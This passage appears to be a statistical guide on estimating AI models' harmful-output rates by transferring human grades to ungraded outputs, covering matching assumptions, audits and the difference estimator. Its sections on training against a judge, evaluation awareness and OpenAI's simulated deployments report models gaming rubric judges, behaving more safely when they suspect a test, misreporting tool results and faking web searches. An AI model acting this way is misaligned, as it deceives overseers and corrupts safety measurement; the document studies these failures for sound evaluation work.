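If complete records are available, the evaluator can use them to estimate the link between grades and the pool-only variable directly. Fairly few may be enough, because the two large files already supply everything else. In Rässler's simulation, 250 complete records removed nearly all of the bias from nearest-donor matching. With 50, the estimates were still within about 0.03 of the true correlation on average, though the intervals contained the true value somewhat less often than they should have.

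Complete records can come from an outside source. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (Fosdick, De Yoreo and Reiter, 2015) uses such records, which it calls "glue", to combine two surveys by the publisher HarperCollins, one of 4,001 people about how they discovered new authors and one of 5,015 people about which authors they read. The polling company CivicScience put both kinds of question in very short surveys on popular websites and linked answers from the same computer. The researchers added these records to the two HarperCollins surveys and fitted one model to all the data.

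Glue replaces the CIA with the assumption that the relationship in the extra records also holds in the main files. The people who answered the website surveys were volunteers, so Fosdick and colleagues didn't trust the glue to show how popular each author was. They used it only to learn how answers to one survey's questions varied with demographics and with answers to the other survey's questions. The evaluator would likewise assume that outputs with the same verdict and the same complaint status are harmful equally often in both sources. This is the transportability assumption with complaint status added to the shared variables.

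Fosdick and colleagues also found that their model, fitted without glue, produced a somewhat stronger link than the conditional independence assumption (CIA) implies, even though the data contained no evidence of a link. An evaluator who uses a flexible model therefore shouldn't assume that a non-zero link comes from the data.

The complete records also have to cover the kind of output that most complaints are about. Suppose the evaluator obtains complaint records for some of the flagged outputs in the graded set, and 70% of those with complaints are harmful. Then 630 of the 900 complaints about flagged outputs would be about harmful ones. But 84% of all complaints are about unflagged outputs, so the possible range for the overall share of complaints that involve harmful outputs only narrows from 0–49% to 11–45%.

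Survey statisticians often can't go back and ask the missing questions, but an evaluator with access to the pool's text can have people grade some of the outputs that drew complaints. If they grade a random sample of 400 of these 5,750 outputs and find 40 harmful, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate doesn't assume conditional independence or transportability.

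The same grades also help estimate how many harmful outputs draw a complaint. If 10% of the complaints concern harmful outputs, then about 575 harmful outputs drew a complaint, or 18% of the estimated 3,140 in the pool. The 18% still depends on transportability, because the 3,140 comes from the graded set.

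## Why the assumptions fail for model-generated text

Survey statisticians can usually expect similar people to give similar answers from one survey to the next. Evaluators of language models have less reason to expect this, because developers keep changing the models and sometimes train them on the very verdicts that the evaluator wants to match on. These are the most common causes of trouble:

| Cause | What fails | Usual error in the pool's failure rate | Warning sign |
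|---|---|---|---|
| The grade depends on details missing from *X* | Transportability, if the details are more common in one file; also the CIA | Either direction | Graded outputs with nearly the same *X* have different grades |
| Graders saw the outputs that looked worst | Transportability | Too high | Harm rates depend on how outputs reached the graders |
| A newer model wrote the pool | Transportability, sometimes overlap | Either direction | A classifier can tell the files apart |
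| The developer trained the model against the judge | Transportability | Too low | A judge not used in training finds more harm |
| The model recognises tests | Transportability | Usually too low | The model mentions being tested more often in file A |
| The failure is very rare | Overlap | Too low | The graded set has no examples |
| A few prompts produced many of the graded outputs | Independence of the grades | None on average, but the margin of error is too small | Far fewer prompts than outputs |

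### Details that the shared variables miss

"Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, but perhaps only one is dangerous. If the shared variables are topic, length and an embedding, an output with one dose looks like an excellent donor for an output with the other.

Embeddings register this kind of edit poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each paired with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Embeddings can also miss reversals of meaning. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models rated an altered sentence at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase in 31% of cases when a word was swapped for its opposite, and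 in 29% when the sentence was negated.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested software that compares embeddings to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. The software caught none of 56 such changes. It flagged a rewrite only when similarity fell below 0.60, but replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96.

Reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Frias compared the two kinds of edit on 20 sentences with nine embedding set-ups, and the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. So the nearest donor for a harmful output may be its harmless opposite instead of a paraphrase. The test sets were small, and some embeddings are much better than others. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with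 the original, the best two set-ups gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score 79–90% of the time.

False claims are also hard to detect this way. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set detectors based on embeddings and similar scores to catch about 95% of answers containing fabrications. On three collections of real model errors, the detectors also flagged 50% to 100% of the faithful answers. They had no false alarms on an artificial test whose wrong answers came from other questions, so an evaluator who tests an embedding on artificial errors could greatly overestimate how well it detects real ones.

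On one of the real collections, a language model did better than embeddings. It flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the fabrications. Embeddings set to catch the same share of fabrications would have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. An evaluator who worries about false claims should therefore add a rubric item about them rather than rely only on a more detailed embedding. Some details aren't in the text, though. If an AI agent reports that it searched the web, only the tool log shows whether it did.

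A missing detail, like any omitted variable, biases the overall rate only if it is more common in one file than in the other. The conditional independence assumption (CIA) fails more easily, because users who notice a dangerous dose may complain about it.

The evaluator can check for this problem by comparing each graded output's grade with that of its nearest graded neighbour. In the running example, 40% of the flagged outputs are harmful, so two of them picked at random have different grades 48% of the time. If nearest neighbours have different grades almost as often, the embedding adds almost no information beyond the judge's verdict.

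### Grading the outputs that looked worst

In the running example, the evaluator chose outputs for grading by the judge's verdict, which is one of the shared variables. Now suppose that someone also skimmed the unflagged outputs and sent the graders the suspicious ones. The graders still find that 2% of them are harmful, but the rate among all the pool's unflagged outputs is only 0.5%. The true failure rate is

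$$0.03\times0.40+0.97\times0.005\approx1.7\%$$

instead of 3.1%. It is outside the 95% interval of 1.9% to 4.3%, which allows only for sampling error.

This requires only that a harmful unflagged output be about four times as likely to reach the graders as a harmless one, which could easily happen if some of the graded outputs came from user reports or keyword searches.

Marella and Pfeffermann, in *Accounting for Non-ignorable Sampling and Nonresponse In Statistical Matching*, study the same problem in surveys. If the graded outputs come from the pool, the relation between the two files is

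$$P_A(y\mid x)=P_B(y\mid x)\times\frac{P(\text{graded}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{graded}\mid x)}$$

The fraction is 1 if the chance of being graded doesn't depend on the grade once *X* is known. Otherwise, ignoring the fraction can severely bias the estimates.

Marella and Pfeffermann distinguish between selection through sampling and selection through nonresponse. Survey designers generally know each person's chance of being sampled, so analysts can correct for it with weights, but they have to model the chance of responding because nobody knows it. An evaluator who sent a random tenth of one queue and a random hundredth of another to the graders can also use weights. User reports are more like survey responses, because nobody knows how likely a user was to report a given output.

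The estimate will be too low if the worst outputs never reach the graders, for example because the legal team handles them separately. The evaluator can't detect this problem from the graded set unless someone recorded how each output reached the graders. Then the evaluator can compare outputs that received the same verdict but came by different routes.

### When a new model writes the pool

Developers often have grades for one version of a model and want to evaluate the next. Suppose that the judge still flags 3% of the new model's outputs and 40% of those are still harmful, but the new model's harmful answers are subtler. If 4% of its unflagged outputs are harmful, the true rate is

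$$0.03\times0.40+0.97\times0.04\approx5.1\%$$

The transferred estimate remains 3.1%, and the verdicts give no hint that anything has changed.

The estimate can also be too high. When models refused dangerous requests in a single stock sentence, a long answer was a sign that the model had complied. Many newer models explain their refusals at some length, so an evaluator who matched new answers to old graded ones by length would treat some refusals as harmful.

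Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In related tests, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Even four sizes of the same Qwen model could be told apart with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. But changing only how one model sampled its words made little difference. The classifier could distinguish two sampling methods with at most 59.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Old grades are therefore probably safer to reuse after a change in sampling settings than after a change of model.

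These results show that models differ in *X*, but not that outputs with the same *X* differ in harm. If the features that distinguish the models matter for harm, though, many of the new outputs will have no close donors.

### Training against the judge

Developers often train a model using a judge's scores as the reward. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This rewards better answers, but also anything else that raises the score. If an evaluator then uses the same judge's verdict as a shared variable, a good verdict no longer indicates the same answer quality as it did before training.

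Suppose training cuts the share of outputs that the judge flags from 3% to 1%, but the true failure rate stays at 3.1%. The old harm rates now give

$$0.01\times0.40+0.99\times0.02\approx2.4\%$$

and the evaluator reports an improvement that didn't happen.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained a model to answer medical questions, with a weaker judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The weaker judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% about 240 steps into training and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak.

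The stronger judge is a model too, so its scores can also be wrong. But if it were just stricter by a fixed amount, its scores wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues also left out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. This reduced the fall on science questions to 16 to 18 points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

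Using a better judge still left some problems. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who gave an overall opinion without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit by stating that they were correct. When a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

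All three studies trained models for answer quality rather than harmlessness, so the size of the effect may differ for safety. Their results are still a good reason to match on the verdict of a judge that the developer didn't use in training. Comparing that judge's verdicts with the training judge's over successive versions of the model would also show whether the two increasingly disagree.

### Models that recognise a test

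If the graded outputs come from a safety test and the pool comes from ordinary use, the model may have behaved differently in the two settings. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% on average, but with only 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. If a test reduced harm by the same proportion in the running example, the evaluator would estimate a rate of 3.1% when the true rate was 4.3%.

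Telling the models that the situation was *real* cut compliance even more, to 12.2%. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters lowers these models' compliance, whether or not it mentions a test. Telling one model that the situation was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30 points.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined whether models suspected they were being tested when no one had told them. Six models received ordinary instructions that were dangerous in context, such as pouring leftover bleach into a beaker of acid waste. In some versions the model answered a chat question, and in others it controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others.

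The setting may explain part of that gap. Models voiced suspicion more often when they gave a single answer than when they controlled the robot step by step (19% versus 6% of episodes), and this model was also much safer in chat. In one episode, it reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and poured the chemicals anyway.

The error could even run the other way. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that models sometimes misbehave in tests because safety researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour. They found that models classified a conversation as an evaluation in 15–55% of cases even when the system prompt said they were deployed. If the models were hiding bad intentions from evaluators, one would expect them to behave well in those cases. But the experiments couldn't cleanly separate the two explanations,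 and a model that hides its intentions might not trust its own guess about being tested.

A test can be useful even if it makes the model suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks would make a model suspicious both in a test and in real use. If those tasks are equally common in both, the test can still be representative.

One check is to compare how often the model mentions being tested in the two files. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a new model and found similar rates in its safety tests and in deployment traffic, except in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A large difference can be a reason to stop. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it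 was being tested. But the check can't detect suspicion the model doesn't express.

### Failures too rare to have donors

Suppose one output in 10,000 reveals a stranger's personal data. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no such output. If it contains none, copying its grades to the ungraded outputs would give an estimated rate of zero, and a model fitted to those grades couldn't estimate the rate any better.

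If graders find no cases of a failure in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 grades that limit is 0.3%, so a pool of 100,000 outputs could still contain about 300 cases, which isn't very reassuring if the failure is serious.

Asking a model each question once can miss many rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For a more cautious model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

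Sampling that many answers is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, drew *k* answers *o*₁ to *o*ₖ from the altered model, and weighted each answer back to the original model:

$$\hat P(\text{harm})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(o_i)}{q(o_i)}\,h(o_i)$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to an answer, and *h* is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original is counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Weighting a graded set to resemble the pool works on the same principle, except that the evaluator has to estimate those weights, while the weights here can be calculated exactly.

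This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to give about the same results. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. It also needs a judge that raises very few false alarms, because they could otherwise far outnumber the real cases when the true rate is one in 10,000. Each estimate applies to a single prompt, although rewording a prompt can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the estimates for one set of prompts and used it to predict the average and worst cases for prompts they hadn't tested.

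### Many outputs from few prompts

Evaluators often sample several outputs from each prompt because writing a good prompt takes more work than generating another output. Outputs from the same prompt tend to get the same grade, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

Suppose 500 graded outputs come from 50 prompts, ten from each, and the grades of two outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. At a harm rate of 2%, this means that if one output is harmful, another from the same prompt has a 31% chance of being harmful too. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel also works for outputs from one prompt. The 500 outputs are worth

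$$\frac{500}{1+(10-1)\times0.3}\approx135$$

independent ones. Sampling more outputs from the same 50 prompts would never get this above 50/0.3, or about 167.

If this applies to both the flagged and the unflagged outputs in the running example, the standard error rises from 0.61 points to 1.17, and the 95% interval widens from 1.9–4.3% to 0.8–5.4%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the 50 prompts are as likely to be unusually safe as unusually dangerous, but an evaluator who ignores the clustering will be far too confident in it.

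The 11,480 episodes in Alt's robot study came from only eleven tasks, and the rate of unsafe actions varied widely between tasks. In the simulator, models acted unsafely in 3 of 60 episodes of one task and 39 of 40 of another. Alt therefore treated the task as the unit of analysis. Unsafe actions were 33 percentage points more common in the simulator than in chat, with a 95% interval of 22 to 43 points. Treating every episode as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of roughly 28 to 38 points.

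An evaluator can do the same with prompts. When bootstrapping, the evaluator would resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, instead of single outputs. Near-copies of a prompt should count as one prompt.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, provides the best field evidence on how well safety results carry over from one model to the next. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. They cut off conversations with an older model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses was the forecast for the new model. Once the new model was in use, the same grader checked its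 real conversations.

Williams and colleagues reused only the old prompts. They generated and graded new outputs instead of transferring old grades, so their method isn't matching. Their forecasts can therefore reflect changes in how the new model writes. The forecasts still go wrong if users start asking for different things, or if the new model works under different conditions in the simulation than in real use.

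Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Actual | Previous model (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misreported tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
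| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. But the simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the eleven rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

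The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. The prompts then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Had it been perfect, the change in prompts would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

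Grades for outputs generated in a test set-up may therefore not apply to the live product, even if the model and prompts are identical. Coding agents are especially hard to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and online services. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools. At first, a model used to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

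The study also shows how misleading deliberately difficult prompts can be. OpenAI's usual safety tests include real prompts that have caused trouble before. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content in response to 19% of these prompts, but in only 0.056% of real conversations. Scores on such prompts don't estimate rates in ordinary use, and changes in the scores were also a poor guide to changes in those rates. Of 13 large changes in real rates of disallowed content, the safety tests got the direction right for 7, and the simulation got it right for 12.

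GPT-5.2 also classified real conversations as evaluations less often than traditional tests, at 5.4% compared with at least 98.9% for each group of tests. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

A model supplied the labels for both the forecasts and the actual rates in the study, so the results measure how well the simulation predicts that model's grades, not human grades. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but these misbehaviours are so rare that even small error rates matter. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, wrongly flagging one good response in 10,000 would double both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast would still look accurate.

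Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Although WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

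The grader also read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore use public prompts to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%.

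## Testing a transfer and correcting it with a random audit

Several checks can expose a bad transfer of grades before anyone relies on it, and most need no new human grades. A failed check is a good reason to distrust the transferred failure rate, but passing every check is much weaker evidence that the rate is right, because the evaluator still hasn't seen whether people would grade the pool's ungraded outputs the same way as similar graded ones.

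### Transferring a known variable

The easiest check is to transfer a variable that both files record and compare the transferred values with the real ones. For example, if a second judge has given a verdict on every output in both files, the evaluator can leave that verdict out of the shared variables, transfer it from the graded set to the pool in the same way as the human grades, and compare the results with the second judge's real verdicts on the pool.

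If the first judge flags 3% of the pool, and the second judge flags 44% of the graded outputs that the first judge flagged and 3% of the others, the transfer predicts that the second judge will flag 4.2% of the pool (0.03 × 0.44 + 0.97 × 0.03). If it actually flags 7%, outputs with the same verdict from the first judge differ between the graded file and the pool, and that difference may also affect human grades.

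If the prediction is right, the matching procedure works and this particular variable carries over. The grade may still not. Output length would be a poor choice for the test, because it could carry over perfectly while harm did not. A second judge's verdict is closer to the grade, but two judges can miss the same subtle harms. Take the case in which a new model's subtler failures raised the true rate to 5.1% while the transferred estimate stayed at 3.1%. If neither judge noticed those failures, the transfer would pass. (After the check, the evaluator should put the hidden variable back among the shared ones.)

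### Leaving out one model or source

If the graded outputs come from several models, the evaluator can test transportability directly. The evaluator leaves out one model, fits the transfer on the others, predicts the failure rate of the model left out, and compares the prediction with the failure rate in the human grades of its outputs. This tests transfer only between models that people have already graded.

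*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a test like this for rates of unsafe responses, and its results suggest that a relationship that holds for most models can fail for the next one. The researchers fitted a line that predicted the rate in one domain from the rate in another, then applied it unchanged to a model they had left out. Over 50 such tests, the median R² was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In 7 of the tests R² was negative, which means the predictions had a larger squared error than the average of the actual rates would have had.

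Leaving out the newest or strongest graded model is closer to the real task than leaving out one chosen at random, because the grades usually come from older models and the ungraded outputs from a newer, stronger one.

When harms are rare, the test may be too weak to detect much. If the 1,000 grades in the running example were spread evenly over four models, each model would have about 125 unflagged outputs. The evaluator would expect 2.5 of them to be harmful at a rate of 2% and 5 at a rate of 4%, and could easily mistake one rate for the other.

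### Comparing the files themselves

A classifier trained to tell the two files apart can detect that they contain different kinds of output, but not that similar outputs have different grades. In the 5.1% case, a classifier given only the judge's verdict would find no difference, because the judge still flagged 3% of the pool. A classifier given the text would probably detect the new model's style, whether or not the style had anything to do with harm. Simpler comparisons of averages or distributions have the same limit, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* points out, because the pool has no outcomes to compare.

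The evaluator can also get more use from the classifier by applying it to the graded set. Among graded outputs with the same verdict, those that the classifier rates most like the pool should be harmful about as often as the rest. If they are harmful more often, the features that the classifier relied on should be added to the shared variables.

Another quick check is the effective sample size, which shows whether a few heavily weighted outputs dominate the estimate. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

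$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

In the running example, 500 outputs have a weight of 6 and 500 have a weight of 194, which gives an effective sample size of 531. (The grades are really worth about 815 random ones. Kish's formula assumes that grades vary equally in every group, but here the heavily weighted group varies less.)

A small effective sample size means the estimate is imprecise, but an estimate can still be wrong when the effective sample size is large. The figure would still be 531 in the 5.1% case. Afrin and Shihab reweighted questions from one task to resemble those of another with almost no overlap, and the median effective sample size was still 23.9 out of a possible 24 because they had capped the largest weights, which left all the weights nearly equal.

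### Varying the assumptions

The National Research Council proposed a rough test of the conditional independence assumption (CIA), which matters when the evaluator wants to relate harm to a pool-only variable such as complaints. For each pool output, the evaluator finds the nearest few donors, usually about five, and builds three matched files:

- The ordinary file uses the nearest donor.
- The high-high file gives outputs with complaints a harmful donor if there is one among the five, and gives the others a harmless donor.
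- The high-low file does the reverse.

If an analysis gives similar results on all three files, the CIA probably isn't crucial to it. If the results differ, the Council advises against using the ordinary match.

Suppose the five nearest donors always have the same verdict as the recipient and are otherwise like random draws. At least one of the five will then be harmful for 92% of flagged outputs and 9.6% of unflagged ones. The harmful share of complaints is 22.5% in the high-high file and 0.2% in the high-low file, so the evaluator can't rely on the 7.9% obtained under the conditional independence assumption.

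But this test works badly for rare yes-or-no grades, because it also changes the overall failure rate. The high-high file contains 1.3% harmful outputs and the high-low file 10.8%, though both should contain 3.1%. Trying several assumed odds ratios between harm and complaints avoids this problem because it keeps both totals fixed. For severity scores, the National Academies describe a version by Rubin that repeats the match under an assumed partial correlation between the two variables, such as 0.5.

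For the failure rate, the evaluator can similarly ask how badly transportability would have to fail before the decision changed. Suppose a developer will release the model only if fewer than 5% of its outputs are harmful. The transferred estimate of 3.1% passes. Each extra percentage point of harm among the pool's unflagged outputs adds 0.97 points to the estimate, which reaches 5% if 3.9% of those outputs are harmful instead of 2%. The upper end of the 95% interval reaches 5% sooner, when 2.7% of them are harmful. Errors about the flagged outputs matter much less. Even if all 3,000 were harmful, the pool's rate would be 4.9%.

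If the graded outputs came from the pool, a figure of 3.9% would mean that a harmful unflagged output was about half as likely to reach the graders as a harmless one. That could easily happen if somebody kept the worst outputs out of the grading queue. If the graders saw a random sample of the unflagged outputs, only chance could produce such a gap. The calculation gives the size of the error that would matter, but the evaluator has to consider how the outputs were chosen to judge how likely that error is.

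### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

Afrin and Shihab proved that no check of this kind can guarantee a transfer. Two pools can be identical in everything the evaluator can observe, even though a quarter of the answers are correct in one and three quarters in the other. Any procedure that uses only the graded set and the pool's unlabelled records receives the same inputs for both pools, so it must give the same probability that an answer is correct. That probability will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of the pools.

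The same argument applies to the running example. The graded set and the verdicts are the same whether 2% or 4% of the pool's unflagged outputs are harmful, so any estimate, whatever algorithm produces it, will be off by about one percentage point or more in one of the two cases.

Methods that estimate a model's performance without new labels commonly avoid the problem by assuming that the relation between features and outcomes hasn't changed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. This is the transportability assumption again. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the task ill-posed if the new data can differ from the old in arbitrary ways.

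Afrin and Shihab also measured how well a popular warning signal works. The signal is the accuracy gap, which is the difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers. They asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, fitted an adjustment to those probabilities on one task, and applied it to another. They did this 1,176 times with 13 judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation.

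In the main experiment, the gap had a correlation of only 0.25 with how much the transferred adjustment worsened the probabilities, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task.

Those labels were more useful for fitting a new adjustment. Afrin and Shihab report a "harm rate", the share of transfers in which the adjusted probabilities had a larger average squared difference from the true outcome than the judge's original ones. It was 0.34 for a transferred adjustment and 0.09 for one fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

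The comparison between 0.34 and 0.09 exaggerates the value of the 16 labels, because the transferred adjustment used Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, while the adjustment fitted to the new labels used temperature scaling, which fits one. When both used Platt scaling, the new labels reduced the rate from 0.34 to 0.12. When both used temperature scaling, the reduction was only from 0.13 to 0.09, which could be chance. The labels also came from fixed rules, such as comparison with an answer key, and not from people.

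Sixteen labels can't replace an audit for rare harm. If 3.1% of a pool is harmful, a random sample of 16 outputs has a 60% chance of containing no harmful ones. A few labels from the new task can still be more useful than many from other tasks, but they work better for correcting an estimate than for certifying it. In simulations, Afrin and Shihab's formal test for bad transfers detected only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labels from the new task.

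### The difference estimator

The evaluator could simply average the grades from a random audit of the pool, but can also use them to correct the transferred ones.

Let ŷᵢ be the transferred grade of pool output *i*, which may be a probability, and let *y*ᵢ be the grade that people would give it. The failure rate of a pool of *N* outputs is always

$$\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

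The first term is the transferred estimate, which the evaluator already has. The second is the average error of the transferred grades. Calculating it exactly would take human grades for the whole pool, but the average error in a random sample *s* of *n* outputs is an unbiased estimate of it. Substituting that gives the difference estimator:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in s}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

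Nothing here requires transportability. If the transferred grades are terrible, the correction is large, but the estimate is still unbiased.

Suppose the evaluator audits 400 outputs of the new model, of which 16 are flagged and 384 are not. People find 7 of the flagged outputs and 15 of the unflagged ones harmful, for a total of 22, or 5.5%. At the transferred rates of 40% for flagged outputs and 2% for unflagged ones, the sample would contain 14.08 harmful outputs, or 3.52%. The transferred rates are therefore too low by an average of 1.98 percentage points in this sample. Adding this to the transferred estimate of 3.14% for all the model's outputs gives a corrected estimate of 5.1%. This is lower than the raw 5.5% because 4% of the sample was flagged, compared with 3% of all outputs.

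Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator in 1976. Machine-learning researchers introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 and call its correction term the "rectifier". *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two methods use the same formula to estimate an average.

The two traditions describe the uncertainty differently. Survey statisticians treat the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in which outputs people grade. The variance is

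$$\left(1-\frac nN\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}$$

where *S*ₑ² is the variance of the errors *y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ across the pool. Prediction-powered inference usually treats the pool as a sample from a larger population, which adds a term for the pool's own sampling error. With 100,000 outputs, the difference is negligible. For the audit of 400, the standard error is about 1.05 points either way, and the 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 7.2%.

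### What the transferred grades are worth

In the 5.1% case, the transferred estimate is 1.94 points too low and has a standard error of 0.61 points. Its typical total error is

$$\sqrt{1.94^2+0.61^2}\approx2.03\text{ points}$$

The average of *n* random grades from this pool has a standard error of 22/√*n* points, so about 120 random grades give as accurate an average as the 1,000 transferred ones. If transportability had held, the transferred grades would have been as accurate as about 815 random ones. The evaluator can't tell from the two files whether the 120 or the 815 applies.

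Adding the transferred grades to an audit reduces its variance by only about 8%, because the grades depend on a verdict that leaves 3,880 of the pool's 5,080 harmful outputs unflagged. Each of those 3,880 has the same transferred grade as the harmless outputs around it.

Bad predictions can even make the plain difference estimator worse than ignoring them. If the evaluator used the judge's raw verdicts as the predictions, counting every flagged output as harmful, the variance would be 17% higher than for the audit grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

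$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i\in s}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i-\frac1n\sum_{i\in s}\hat y_i\right),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The best value for the raw verdicts is 0.36, which turns the 17% increase in variance into an 8% reduction. Mozer points out that weighting the predictions by λ is also an old survey method, the generalised regression estimator, with λ as the regression coefficient.

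The evaluator can't estimate λ well from a small audit. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to derive rules of thumb for small evaluations. By these rules, a judge is worth using if its scores explain at least 40% of the variation in human grades, and too poor to use if they explain less than 20%. Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. The verdict in the running example explains about 8% of the variation, so an evaluator who followed this advice would just average the audit grades.

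### Giving some outputs a better chance

An audit doesn't have to give every output the same chance of selection. If output *i* has a known probability πᵢ of selection, the evaluator divides its error by that probability:

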